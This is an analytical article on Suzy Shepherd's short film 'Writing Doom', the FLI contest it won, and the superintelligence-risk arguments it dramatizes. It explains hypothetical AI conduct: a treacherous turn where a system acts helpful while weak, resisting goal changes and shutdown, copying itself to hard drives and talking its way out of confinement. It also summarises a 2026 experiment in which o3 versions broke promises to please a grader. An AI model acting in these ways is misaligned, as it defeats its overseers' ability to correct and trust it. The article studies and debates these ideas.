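# Suzy Shepherd's "Writing Doom" and the dramatization of superintelligence risk on film

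## Suzy Shepherd, the contest and the making of the film

The British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd wrote and directed "Writing Doom", a 27-minute fiction film, in 2024. Its characters are television writers who have to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of their next season. A new colleague with a PhD in machine learning explains to them why such a system would be dangerous. The film won the grand prize in Superintelligence Imagined, a contest that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran that year for creative work on the risks of superintelligence. FLI is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

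An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) gave entrants nearly the same definition, which covers both a single very powerful machine and a large number of weaker systems that together outdo people. Developers might build a superintelligence with new training methods, or they might build a less capable system that can improve itself. In this second process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. FLI warned that it could end in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in capability.

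The definition covers what a superintelligence can do, not what it is trying to do, so a superintelligence need not be hostile. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it could do otherwise. That condition matters because a weak system that follows instructions for lack of any other option has not shown that it would follow them if it had one. The fear behind the contest is that a system far more capable than people will pursue something its makers never intended.

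### From documentary to fiction

Shepherd came to "Writing Doom" from factual film. Shortverse's *Suzy Shepherd*, a profile on a website for short films, describes her as an established editor, producer and director who specialises in short documentary and factual work and has made films for the University of Oxford, the World Health Organization, NHS England and the BBC. A documentary she co-directed and edited premiered in 2022 at BFI Flare, the British Film Institute's LGBTQIA+ festival in London. Such clients presumably want specialist subjects explained plainly to people who will watch for only a few minutes, and the contest required much the same.

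In March 2024, eleven weeks before the contest opened, Giving What We Can released a video that Shepherd had directed and edited. The organisation encourages people to pledge part of their income to highly cost-effective charities. In *New video*, the video's presenter, Adams (2024), described asking passers-by in London about charity and where they thought they stood on the global income scale. Adams added that a video like it would generally cost between £10,000 and £20,000.

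That job also placed Shepherd near the people who worry most about superintelligence. Giving What We Can (GWWC) is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members count advanced AI among the gravest risks. A 2025 essay on the movement's main forum, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, introduces Shepherd as the maker of "that GWWC ad", which is probably the London video. In a later forum post about her next film, *Seat at the Table*, she wrote that she had got into the subject of AI risk because it was interesting, and not only because it was important.

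Shepherd's formal training in editing seems to have come after "Writing Doom". In an application for a small grant on the funding site Manifund, Shepherd (2026) wrote that she had spent the previous 18 months on an MFA in film editing, which would mean she started the course after the film's release. She won the Royal Television Society's student award for postgraduate editing on 12 June 2026 (British Cinematographer, *Royal Television Society presents winners of Student Television Awards 2026*, 2026).

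The winning film was "Roar of the Tiger", a documentary of just under 26 minutes about India's growing tiger population and the people who have to live beside it. The National Film and Television School's *Roar of the Tiger* (2025) credits Tushar Bhojwani as director and Shepherd as editor. The jury praised her for "seamlessly piecing together many different types of media", according to IBC's *RTS names Chair of Student Television Awards at annual ceremony* (2026). The award is good evidence of her skill in editing factual film, but it has little bearing on "Writing Doom", which depends on dialogue and actors. Her listed work before 2024 includes no fiction.

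### A brief with its answer in it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and became widely known in 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. Its podcast describes the organisation's work as grantmaking, educational outreach, and advocacy to the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. The contest was part of its outreach. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told FAD Magazine, an art magazine that announced the contest's launch, that it was crucial for the public to understand what superintelligent AI could mean, and that art was a powerful teaching tool.

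Entries had to help an audience of the entrant's choosing answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" FLI accepted submissions from 31 May to 31 August 2024 and planned to announce the winners on 25 October. Entry was free and open to people of any age in any country. Entries could be in any medium but had to be in English and available online. FLI received more than 180 submissions.

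The contest rules barred entrants from publishing their work before FLI announced the results. The blogger Pluimers (2025), in *Writing Doom*, dates the film's YouTube release to 24 October 2024, a day ahead of the timetable. Shepherd may have started on the 27-minute drama before the three-month contest opened. The rules did not bar earlier work, and FLI gave an honourable mention to an animated film whose maker had produced part of it before the contest began.

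FLI gave its own answer to the question in the contest brief, writing that if people create agents more capable than themselves in every way, "humanity should expect to lose control by default". "By default" here means roughly "unless somebody acts to prevent it". Greater capability alone does not determine what the agents would try to achieve, or whether taking control would help them achieve it. A sceptic will want both steps explained, and FLI left that to the reading list and the entrants. FLI also told entrants that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of "a system of this kind" by 2027, and added in a note that the forecast was for "High-Level Machine Intelligence", the survey's category rather than FLI's own definition.

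The reading lists survive in an earlier copy of the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined*. Five items make the case for the risks. Two of them are FLI's own publications and a third is a talk by Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders. Three more texts appear under the heading of arguments against:

- Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022) looks for gaps in the standard argument, for instance in the assumption that advanced systems will single-mindedly pursue goals.
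- Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), hold that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution, and that a machine can be intelligent without it.
- David Krueger's "A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails" (2019) is less an objection than an inventory of the sensible rules of thumb by which an outsider would dismiss the whole subject.

These are serious texts, and LeCun is among the best-known sceptics in the field, but FLI gave a tactical reason for listing them. It wrote that even entrants who shared "our view" might be addressing a sceptical audience, and so might want to answer some of the objections in their work. An entry that ended by agreeing with Zador and LeCun would have struggled to answer the set question at all. The brief more or less invited entries to give the doubts a fair hearing before reaching FLI's conclusion, and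 a room full of writers who disagree suits that purpose well.

### The judges and the extra $20,000

The judges scored entries on three criteria. FLI considered the first, effectiveness at conveying the risks of superintelligence, the most important, and warned that entries weak on it were "very unlikely to succeed". The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility, which FLI wanted because an unrealistic artwork is unlikely to motivate an audience to take the issue seriously. Asking for accuracy because it persuades can still produce an accurate film, but it is different from asking whether the danger is real. The third criterion was accessibility and portability, meaning how easily a large and varied public could see and enjoy the work.

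Nine people made up the panel, and most of them work in communication, ethics or policy:

| Judge | Work at the time, as FLI described it |
|---|---|
| Eddy Altmann | Chief technology officer of Creative Conscience, a nonprofit for socially minded creative work |
| Ben Cumming | Communications director of FLI |
| Beatrice Erkers | Director of the Existential Hope programme at the Foresight Institute |
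| Alexis Harrell | Graduate student in data and society; teaches AI governance at BlueDot Impact |
| Justin Liang | Head of compliance for Google's hardware division |
| Sofia Pires | Brand strategist and writer on AI |
| Elise Racine | Artist and Oxford doctoral candidate; teaches AI governance at BlueDot Impact |
| Emily Schwartz | Communications strategist who worked with the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen |
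| Nell Watson | Adviser and author on AI ethics and safety |

None of the biographies describes a person who builds or trains AI systems for a living, and none describes a professional filmmaker. The panel was well placed to judge whether an entry would get through to a general audience. On whether its technical claims were right, or whether it was good cinema, the panel's word carries less weight. It was also a fairly sympathetic panel. Cumming worked for the organiser, and Schwartz had shared a conference stage with Aguirre earlier that year. (FAD Magazine's launch notice had named Aguirre himself as a judge, but he is not among the final nine.)

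The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had planned to give $10,000 to each of five winners. It then added a $20,000 grand prize for "Writing Doom", which brought the total to $70,000 and the number of prizes to six. FLI said the film stood out for delivering the contest's key message while being "a striking and entertaining piece of media". In its announcement, FLI credits the panel with selecting the grand prize winner, but also presents the extra money as its own response to the film ("we were so impressed"). The announcement includes no scores, so it is unknown how far the film was ahead of the other winners.

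FLI published excerpts of comments from two judges. Altmann praised the production quality and the balance between engaging viewers and informing them, and thought the characters' different perspectives would help an audience connect. Pires called the script "amazing" and admired how many issues it covered, including how tools like ChatGPT might develop into a superintelligence. She singled out its version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Shepherd recasts it as a game of chess. In these excerpts, the judges discuss how well the film explains its subject but not whether the explanation is correct.

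The other winners included a set of magazine covers from the future and a graphic novel about a spaceship's AI. Two more winners each did half of what Shepherd did, which was to explain the risks through a story. The Canadian YouTube channel Dr Waku interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and presented his account of the risks to the general public. Racine valued the credibility that Bengio brought. Altmann found the video "incredibly detailed and informative" but thought that a series of short clips would probably work much better. The German writer Karl von Wendt entered "The Great Plan", a story in which a president announces a scheme to an ecstatic audience, while the people who must carry it out are not allowed to ask what all the new data centres are for. Harrell liked that von Wendt never explains the plan. He conveys a superintelligence by keeping it incomprehensible, whereas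 Shepherd has her characters argue about one until they understand the problem.

Judges found several of the other videos too long. Altmann struggled to stay engaged through an animated guide of an hour and twenty minutes, and Erkers wished that a 34-minute video on humanity's long-term future had lasted between seven and twelve. "Writing Doom" is not much shorter than the 34-minute video, but neither published comment on it mentions its length. This is weak evidence, because FLI chose which remarks to print and different judges commented on different entries, but it fits the idea that viewers will sit through more exposition when people they find funny are arguing about it.

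FLI continued to support Shepherd's work after the prize. On 8 November 2024, two weeks after the results, it released a podcast interview with her, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024), including segments on humour, concise writing and getting feedback. It later helped to pay for "Seat at the Table", whose two funders, according to Shepherd, were FLI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on AI risk. FLI also has a standing programme for creators who raise awareness of AI risk, the *Digital Media Accelerator*, but Shepherd does not say whether her grant came from it.

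None of this was improper. Shepherd entered an open contest, and FLI printed Cumming's job title beside his name. But FLI had already concluded that humanity would lose control by default when it praised and publicised the film and backed Shepherd, so its approval cannot show that the film's argument for that conclusion is sound or that the film persuades people who start out unconvinced. The grand prize shows only that a panel made up largely of professional communicators, most of them already concerned about AI, thought Shepherd had put the case to a general audience better than any other entrant.

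## The film's case that a superintelligence could not be beaten

When the writers in "Writing Doom" learn that their next villain must be an artificial superintelligence, one complains that it would be too easy to defeat. Another answers that defeating it would be impossible, and most of the rest of the film is an argument for that answer. Max, the newcomer, who is still working on a PhD in machine learning, makes most of the argument, with help from Gail, the show's technology consultant. Hardly any of the ideas are new, and most appear in Nick Bostrom's book "Superintelligence" (2014) or in the online writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on AI risk. Shepherd compresses the ideas so much that she changes a few of them.

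### From undergraduate to superhuman

One character, a writer, doubts that anything could be smarter than a human. The reply is that intelligence has no theoretical limit, so something could one day be as far above people in intelligence as people are above ants. Physics surely sets some limit on what a machine can compute, but the argument still works if that limit is far above the human brain.

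Recursive self-improvement then explains how a machine might get there: once people have taught it to code, it keeps improving its own code until, "boom, postgraduate reasoning ability". The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom attached a condition that the film leaves out. He wrote the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

*rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

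A system's rate of improvement is optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the next improvement is to make. A system that works on itself adds optimisation power. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance also rises, and progress may be steady or gradually stop.

There is now some evidence on this from METR, which evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the developer Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending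 on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR also saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop the pace from rising further. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders cannot check the denominator of Bostrom's fraction.

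Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". In a looser sense, it has started, because AI systems already help to build better ones. The film's remark that chatbots reason at "undergraduate level" is also out of date, since Anthropic now delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, and that work is beyond undergraduate level.

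### Wanting without a mind

The sceptics next object that a machine cannot want anything. The reply is that "wanting" is only shorthand, as when people say that genes "want" us to survive. Genes decide nothing, but they affect the world in ways that help them spread. On this view, a superintelligence could "want" something without being conscious, as long as its behaviour reliably brought about some result.

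The first example is a program trained to win at chess. Training it to win means pushing its probability of winning as high as possible, and a system with enough general intelligence might raise that probability by seizing the world's computers and electricity to learn more chess. In this scenario, hospitals lose power, food supplies fail and millions starve. When a colleague finds this unlikely for a chess program, the example changes to a system that is asked to cure cancer and uses every computer on Earth to run through drug compounds. Somebody then proposes a broader goal, happiness, and defines it as dopamine. The system puts a trillion rats in cages and feeds them heroin, and it might then do the same to people.

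Computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself. Bostrom has the happiness example, with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres where Shepherd has rats. He also separated two kinds of failure that the film runs together. The dopamine case is "perverse instantiation": the system satisfies the wording of a goal and defeats its purpose. The chess case is "infrastructure profusion": the goal is harmless, but the system turns everything within reach into means for it. (The film also has a slip here. Chess does not have more board positions than the universe has atoms. It has something like 10^45 legal positions, against roughly 10^80 atoms. It is the number of possible games that is larger.)

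The step from the gene shorthand to the seized power stations is weaker than it looks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, accept the shorthand but use it to argue against the conclusion. They treat a goal as a compact description derived from how a system behaves. If "wants to win at chess" only summarises a system's moves on the board, it gives no reason to expect the system to act outside the game, for example by seizing power stations.

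They extend the point even to a system with an explicit internal objective. Their example is a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. As the number of plans grows, they expect it to pick nonsense that happens to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. They do not expect it to pick a plan to hack the server or blackmail the management.

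Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gives the pessimists' answer, which is that training will tend to select for the creative pursuit of long-term goals because it is a simple way to do well at many complex tasks. This is a prediction about future training, and the film's gene comparison doesn't show whether it is right.

### Genes and contraceptives

Most newcomers object that a superintelligence would be smart enough to know what we meant. The film replies that people know sex evolved to be pleasant because it leads to reproduction, and they invented condoms anyway. Understanding the purpose behind a desire does not make anyone adopt that purpose.

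It works as a reply to that objection, but it causes trouble when the film relies on it for more. One writer says that a chatbot knows roughly what human values are, but what it "actually wants" is to predict the next token (the next fragment of text). The gene comparison suggests otherwise. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they want sex and music, so a network trained to predict text need not want to predict text. In the chess story the machine pursues exactly what its makers mistakenly rewarded, while in the contraception story it ends up pursuing something they didn't reward. These failures call for different remedies, but a viewer could easily leave thinking that careful wording would prevent both.

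Pope has attacked the evolution analogy itself. Evolution shaped the brain's learning machinery but could not correct what a person learned from day to day, whereas developers adjust a network directly in response to what it does. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, calls their reasoning more an extended metaphor than an argument, with no theory that data could refute. The analogy still proves that selection *can* produce a mind with goals of its own, but these criticisms mean it can't show how often that will happen. A running joke in the film makes nearly the same point, with somebody protesting that they do want to have babies each time the condoms come up.

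### A five-year-old hires a chief executive

Developers train a modern AI system by watching what it does and giving it, in the film's phrase, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, rather than by writing values into it. The film uses its longest analogy to address whether they could watch for suspicious behaviour and switch the system off.

"Writing Doom" compares people trying to choose a safe AI to a five-year-old who has inherited a company worth billions and needs an adult to run it. Every candidate is smarter than the child, who can only give them trials and look out for anything odd. But the candidates know they are being watched, and one who means to rob the child will be kind and helpful until he controls enough of the company to turn on the child. The child is also *more* likely to hire a bad adult than a good one, because an adult who forbids ice cream for dinner every night seems meaner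 than one who says ice cream is great for your teeth. The film argues that people can't keep trying AIs until one works out, because once they have built AI into their whole way of life, they have "basically one chance".

The child stands for the developers, the trials for training, and the robbery for what Bostrom named the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Cotra's original story has an eight-year-old and a company worth $1 trillion, and it works through the tests the child might try. The child could ask candidates to explain their strategies, but would not know a good strategy from one that only sounded good. If the child picked the adult whose decisions were closest to the child's own, the company would be run either on an eight-year-old's judgement or by someone pretending to share it. Giving each candidate temporary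 control would show only who made the child happiest or seemed to put the most money in the bank.

Cotra also sorts the candidates into three types, which the film reduces to two. Saints want to help; Schemers have their own agenda and behave well to get the job; and Sycophants do whatever earns the child's approval. Shepherd's ice-cream adult could be a Sycophant and her robber is a Schemer, but she calls both evil. Only a Schemer is waiting to make a treacherous turn. A Sycophant can still do great harm, such as by faking good results, but optimists hope to use Sycophants as guards by rewarding them for reporting other models. Pessimists expect most models to be Schemers, who would gain more by cooperating with one another than by reporting one another.

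The best recent evidence concerns something close to a Sycophant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the child's problem. A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained copies on invented documents, teaching one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and another that it rewards honesty. They then set a coding task that forced a choice between finishing and keeping an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when taught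 that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

So the film was right that approval can produce good behaviour for the wrong reason, and in this run the problem grew with training. The experiment does not show a treacherous turn, because it cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. It does suggest a test that nobody in the writers' room thinks of. The child could change what a candidate believes the child wants, and see whether the candidate's behaviour changes to match.

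Holden Karnofsky, whose blog Cold Takes first published Cotra's story, retells it in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* but rejects the conclusion that "we're doomed" if powerful AI comes soon.

### Are most possible goals bad ones?

A writer says that anything you program a superintelligence to do would "just go weirdly wrong". This claim rests on a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, you should expect an X unless you have a strong reason to expect a Y. Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have one of the others.

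Belrose and Pope answer with a parody that applies the same counting to a network learning to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways of assigning sums to pairs. Training on 992 examples leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) of them, and practically all of these give wrong answers on new problems. If counting were a reliable guide, the network would fail, but it learns to add. Training does not pick at random from everything that fits the data, so Belrose and Pope see no reason to suppose that it picks goals at random. They put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1%.

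Their critics reply in the comments that one must weight the possibilities by simplicity before counting them. Addition is a simple rule, so a weighted count predicts success there. Goals differ from addition because a capable schemer with *any* goal would give the right answers in training, so the training data cannot rule its goal out. Another commenter points to a video-game agent that learned to run right when it was supposed to collect a coin. Its trainers fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this fix would work on a model that tracks its grader, because such a model would score well on the new episodes too.

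The parody seriously weakens "weirdly wrong", and 0.1% still looks far too confident. But the parody doesn't affect the ice cream part of the child story, which doesn't rely on counting. That part illustrates a good point, that a judge with predictable blind spots will reward whoever exploits them.

### Ants and locked rooms

The film then argues that a system will need power, resources and control whatever its ultimate goal, and will try to make sure that nobody can stop it. These are instrumental goals, useful for almost any final goal. Omohundro derived them from the behaviour of an idealised rational agent, and Bostrom made them central to his book. When somebody objects that a machine can't be evil, the film's answer is that indifference is enough. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating the ants. The film credits this image to Stephen Hawking,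 who used it in 2015 when answering questions from the public.

An AI could have a reason to seize power and still have stronger reasons not to. A chess program might gain a little from a second power station, but it has reason to leave the station alone if the attempt could get it switched off, or if its goal covers only the current game. Omohundro's robot is dangerous "without special precautions", and the film leaves out that qualification.

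One writer now suggests treating the machine like a nuclear weapon and making sure nobody deploys it. The reply is that its mere existence is dangerous, because nobody can keep it locked up. Even if it were underground with no internet, it would talk its way out. If only trained staff were allowed near it, they would be like Neanderthals guarding Einstein, and one of them would eventually give in. Yudkowsky tried this out in 2002 by playing a confined AI over text chat. He persuaded his first two opponents to release him, but he never published the conversations, so the result is poor evidence.

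In the film, a colleague protests that "it's a smartass" cannot be the answer to everything. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* makes the same complaint, calling the superintelligence of such stories a "quasi-magical entity". The film's better reply, which doesn't depend on near-magical abilities, is that nobody would lock the machine up in the first place, because companies want it to be useful. They already connect their models to the internet and let them deploy code.

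### Team Human against Team ASI

A colleague reminds Gail of her opinion pieces about how new technologies scare idiots. Gail says that dismissing such fears is a good rule of thumb, but that it should start an inquiry, not end it. The writers then test these ideas in a game of move and countermove.

Team Human first asks the machine to let them change its goals, and it refuses. The argument is that Gandhi would not take a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. The example is Yudkowsky's, and it is sound for an agent with one settled goal. People, however, sometimes wish they had different wants. In the same exchange, a writer admits to sometimes wishing not to want an ex-wife. When someone objects that a clever machine would see that its goal was bad, the others ask according to whom, and mention clever psychopaths. Bostrom called this idea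 the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

So Team Human tries force. The machine has already put a million copies of itself on a million hard drives, and it taunts them that they don't even know what human values are, so they wouldn't know what to change its code to. The taunt is a stronger argument than the copies, because a copy on a hard drive does nothing until it runs, and the largest models run on racks of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than hard drives.

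The last move is to cut the power. One player says that a machine has no survival instinct, but it cannot win at chess while it is off, so it would guard against this too. Cutting the power everywhere would mean persuading the whole world to give up electricity at once to fight an enemy nobody can see. All this also assumes that the machine showed its intentions too early, when it would have waited, like the adult in the five-year-old's company.

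### Losing to Stockfish

When pressed to explain how the machine would do all these things, its defender says, "I don't know". Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish likewise doesn't know which moves will beat them, only that they will lose. Yudkowsky made the same point about Garry Kasparov in 2008. This is a proper answer to the demand for details, because a gap in skill can justify confidence in an outcome even when no one can predict the steps.

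But chess players start with equal forces. A strong player who begins a queen ahead can beat Stockfish, even though Stockfish is much better at chess, and people would control the power stations, chip factories and armies at the start of a conflict with a machine. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that society can withhold power from a very capable system. They also expect the outside world to slow AI down. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises the reasoning that products such as self-driving cars must fail in real conditions to improve, which takes time, and that people may not volunteer as test subjects.

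METR's findings partly answer this by suggesting that AI research can speed up without waiting for wider changes in the economy. But they come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and they do not show that the rest of the economy will follow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust AI with important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. This is like the child's trial period, and the o3 results are a reason to trust such a trial less for AI than for a car. The machine's victory in the game therefore depends less on its intelligence than on two earlier assumptions: that it has a goal it would want to hide, and that people give it power before they discover that goal.

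The film presents its case as uncertain. The speech that states its thesis repeats the contest brief's "lose control by default" almost word for word, but the speaker then admits that it is all hypothetical, that the arguments are "really fuzzy" and that maybe it won't happen. Earlier, Max says that, according to some of the best counterarguments, the field misunderstands how goals form. Max also says "we've basically no idea" how they form in current AI.

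## How Shepherd turns the argument into drama

A television season needs an enemy that the heroes can beat, but only with enough effort to create suspense. The superintelligence that Max describes leaves the heroes with nothing useful to do, which would leave the season without a plot, and Shepherd makes this problem her story. The writers in "Writing Doom" have met to fill a season rather than to decide whether AI is dangerous, and they can't fill it until they know what their villain wants, how it became so clever and why nobody switches it off. A newcomer to the subject would ask the same questions.

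The setting also lets the writers interrupt. When Max first describes an AI that acts helpful until it is too strong to stop, someone tells him that it "sounds a bit contrived", which could be a script editor's complaint about a weak plot twist or a sceptic's objection to the argument. Max answers both with the story of the five-year-old who inherits a company.

### Five people and their jobs

The show within the film, about to enter its sixth season, follows the British intelligence services as new technologies change how the world is governed. Jerry (Mike Kelson), the head writer since the beginning, insists it is speculative fiction, not science fiction. When he hears that the executives want a superintelligence as the main villain, he assumes Max put them up to it. Jerry's role in the debate is to resist the idea, which he does partly out of snobbery, because he thinks it belongs to a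 lower genre than his. Plenty of viewers will have dismissed the subject for the same reason.

Max (Adam Lloyd-James) knows the subject but has no standing with the others. He is there because readers of his popular fan fiction about the show petitioned to get him into the room. The others would probably defer to a famous professor, but they can be rude to Max, and he has to keep finding plainer ways to explain things. When he admits that nobody really knows how an AI's goals form, someone asks what his PhD was in again. A viewer's post, *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), recommends the film to people of any background, partly because its only AI researcher "does not speak technical".

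Gail (Amantha Edmead), the technology consultant, usually mocks fears like Max's in print. She starts the meeting with more immediate problems, such as chatbots replacing office workers and disrupting the creative industries, "including writing", and gets the reply "I'll believe that when I see it." By the middle of the film she is supplying arguments for Max's side. Her change of mind is more persuasive than his speeches because she is giving up a view she has defended publicly, while he arrived with his opinions already formed.

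Anders (Aleksander Varadian) studied international relations, and he begins by saying that autonomous weapons will have a big impact on "wars and stuff". The others tease him, but he also draws comparisons with other dangerous technologies. Mimi, who joined the previous season, makes many of the jokes.

The characters mainly represent positions in the argument. The audience learns almost nothing about them beyond what advances the discussion, which is reasonable in a 27-minute film but leaves viewers little to care about except who is right.

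### Ants with human brains

Shepherd uses many of the jokes to explain ideas. When a writer objects that the machine has no "agency", Mimi asks whether that means it is disempowered. Told that it means the machine can't initiate action, she asks, "So it's got ADHD?" Her two wrong guesses help viewers who don't know this sense of the word see that it means the ability to act unprompted. The conversation can then move on to whether a machine could want anything.

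A better joke concerns the 1998 animated film "Antz". One of the writers says that a superintelligence can't be the villain of their show any more than humans could be the villain of a film about ants. A colleague is pretty sure that "Antz" did exactly that. The reply is that it did, but it gave the ants human-level intelligence to compensate. Adventure stories usually deal with a hopeless mismatch this way, by strengthening the weaker side or weakening the stronger one until the fight is fair. This is also why films about killer robots give audiences so little idea of what fighting a superintelligence would be like.

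Shepherd keeps the joke running. When Gail makes her serious point about an anthill in the way of a dam, somebody asks if she is quoting the film, and she says the quote is from Stephen Hawking. Later a writer calls it "the Antz film quote" anyway. By then the audience has heard people compared to ants several times, mostly as part of a gag.

### The doubters play the machine

The game of Team Human against Team ASI begins with a quick poll on who takes the danger seriously. The players are then put on the sides opposite to their beliefs, so the two who are worried have to save humanity, while Gail and Anders have to play the superintelligence. The stated reason is "I want everyone to actually think about this". This is the film's best dramatic idea, because people who have spent the meeting looking for holes in the argument now have to use it to win. The game also gives the villain its only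 lines, as when one player says, "I'm going to stop you, and I'm smarter than you."

The most affecting speech in the film presents the machine's point of view. The speaker suggests that humans may have come to enjoy harmony because rushing water and birdsong were signs of a good place to live. Our genes never meant us to play guitar riffs, but if they turned up one day to correct the mistake and take away our love of music, we would refuse, even if they promised we wouldn't miss it. The speaker says that destroying humanity might be "like music" to the machine, or like cutting down a tree to make a guitar.

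A good villain needs a motive that the audience can feel, and this speech provides one for the superintelligence. Its goal can be an accident and still be what it protects above everything else. But the speech relies on giving the machine a human love of music, in a film whose characters keep accusing one another of anthropomorphising, or treating a machine as if it had a human mind. The earlier comparison with genes avoided this because genes feel nothing. In one of the YouTube comments that Pluimers collected, a viewer struck by the guitar went on to worry that people might be "farmed for their pleasure". The image can encourage this fear of a machine that enjoys things, although the film's argument requires only that the machine be indifferent.

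### "They just lose"

After Team Human has run out of moves, someone protests that humans have survived everything, and someone else replies that the Neanderthals didn't. When somebody says it isn't a fair fight, one of the regular writers agrees and complains that the others always mock this point. The writer says Western story arcs train people to believe that any fight can be won. The group has been trying to design an enemy that takes some struggle to defeat: "Not too much, not too little, just enough for a season." In the real world, the writer says, people sometimes just lose, without a story or a meaning, and "we could just lose".

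Until this speech, the unbeatable villain has been a problem only for the writers' schedule. The speech challenges the audience, who may have been waiting for a clever trick that saves everyone, by suggesting that their only reason to expect one is that they have seen so many films. This is a fair warning about a bad reason for confidence, but it does not show that humanity would lose, because a belief people picked up from films can still be true.

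Films may also do the opposite and teach people to fear the future. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based an earlier contest, the *Worldbuilding competition*, with up to $100,000 in prizes, on the complaint that media portrayals of the future are overwhelmingly dystopian. A dystopia can still have heroes who win, so FLI and Shepherd's writer could both be right. But anyone who distrusts the hope that films teach should distrust the fear just as much.

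One of the writers then suggests an easy way out, in which the superintelligence has an off switch and the heroes climb a tower and throw a MacGuffin (an object that matters only because the plot needs it) into a volcano. The reply is that they could write that, but it isn't what the show is about. Jerry calls the producers. He never says he has changed his mind, but he would rather give up the villain than fake a victory over it. He scoffed at the villain that morning out of pride in serious, grown-up television, and he refuses to write a false ending for the same reason.

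### Dropping the "super"

The producers tell him to drop the "super" and "just do a normal AI story". It is a good joke about television, where a phone call can remove an enemy that nobody can defeat. The change would also let everybody forget the discussion and write about a rogue chatbot. The writers instead keep the superintelligence but move the show from the future to the present, before one exists and "when we still have a bit of time". They make the season about preventing anyone from building one, at least until people know what they are doing. It is unclear how much time they have, because Max has just said that superintelligence could arrive in 2070 or 2030.

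The new plot resembles one the room rejected earlier. Someone had proposed treating the machine like a nuclear weapon and making sure no country deployed it. They all knew how to write that kind of story, the person said, because they had covered engineered pandemics in Season 3. Max objected that a superintelligence is dangerous as soon as it exists. So the writers keep the familiar plot, but now the machine must be stopped before it is built, not just before it is deployed. The opponents become companies and governments in an arms race, whom a hero can outwit, expose or persuade. The season again has an enemy that can be beaten with some struggle, although the speech had just warned people not to count on that.

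It is a neat solution to the story problem, but Shepherd rushes the political one. The writers have argued over every step of the danger, yet they accept the remedy almost at once. In a few lines they propose a pause, more research into how the systems work, and "governing strategy and international collaboration". Anders points out that a ceasefire doesn't always mean de-escalation, and a colleague answers that it gains time. Nobody asks what people would give up under a pause or who would enforce it, though Max's opponents would have pressed these questions half an hour earlier. FLI had also called for a pause in its 2023 open letter.

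### Argument as action

In her summary for the Future of Life Institute, Shepherd says the film is meant to explain the main ideas of AI safety to a wide public. Talk is enough for that, but it makes drama harder, because the characters risk nothing worse than a bad sixth season. No machine appears and nobody is hurt, so Shepherd explains the danger and leaves the audience to imagine it. She dramatises how a group of people come to take that danger seriously, and mostly does it well, through the swapped sides, Gail's shift and Jerry's phone call.

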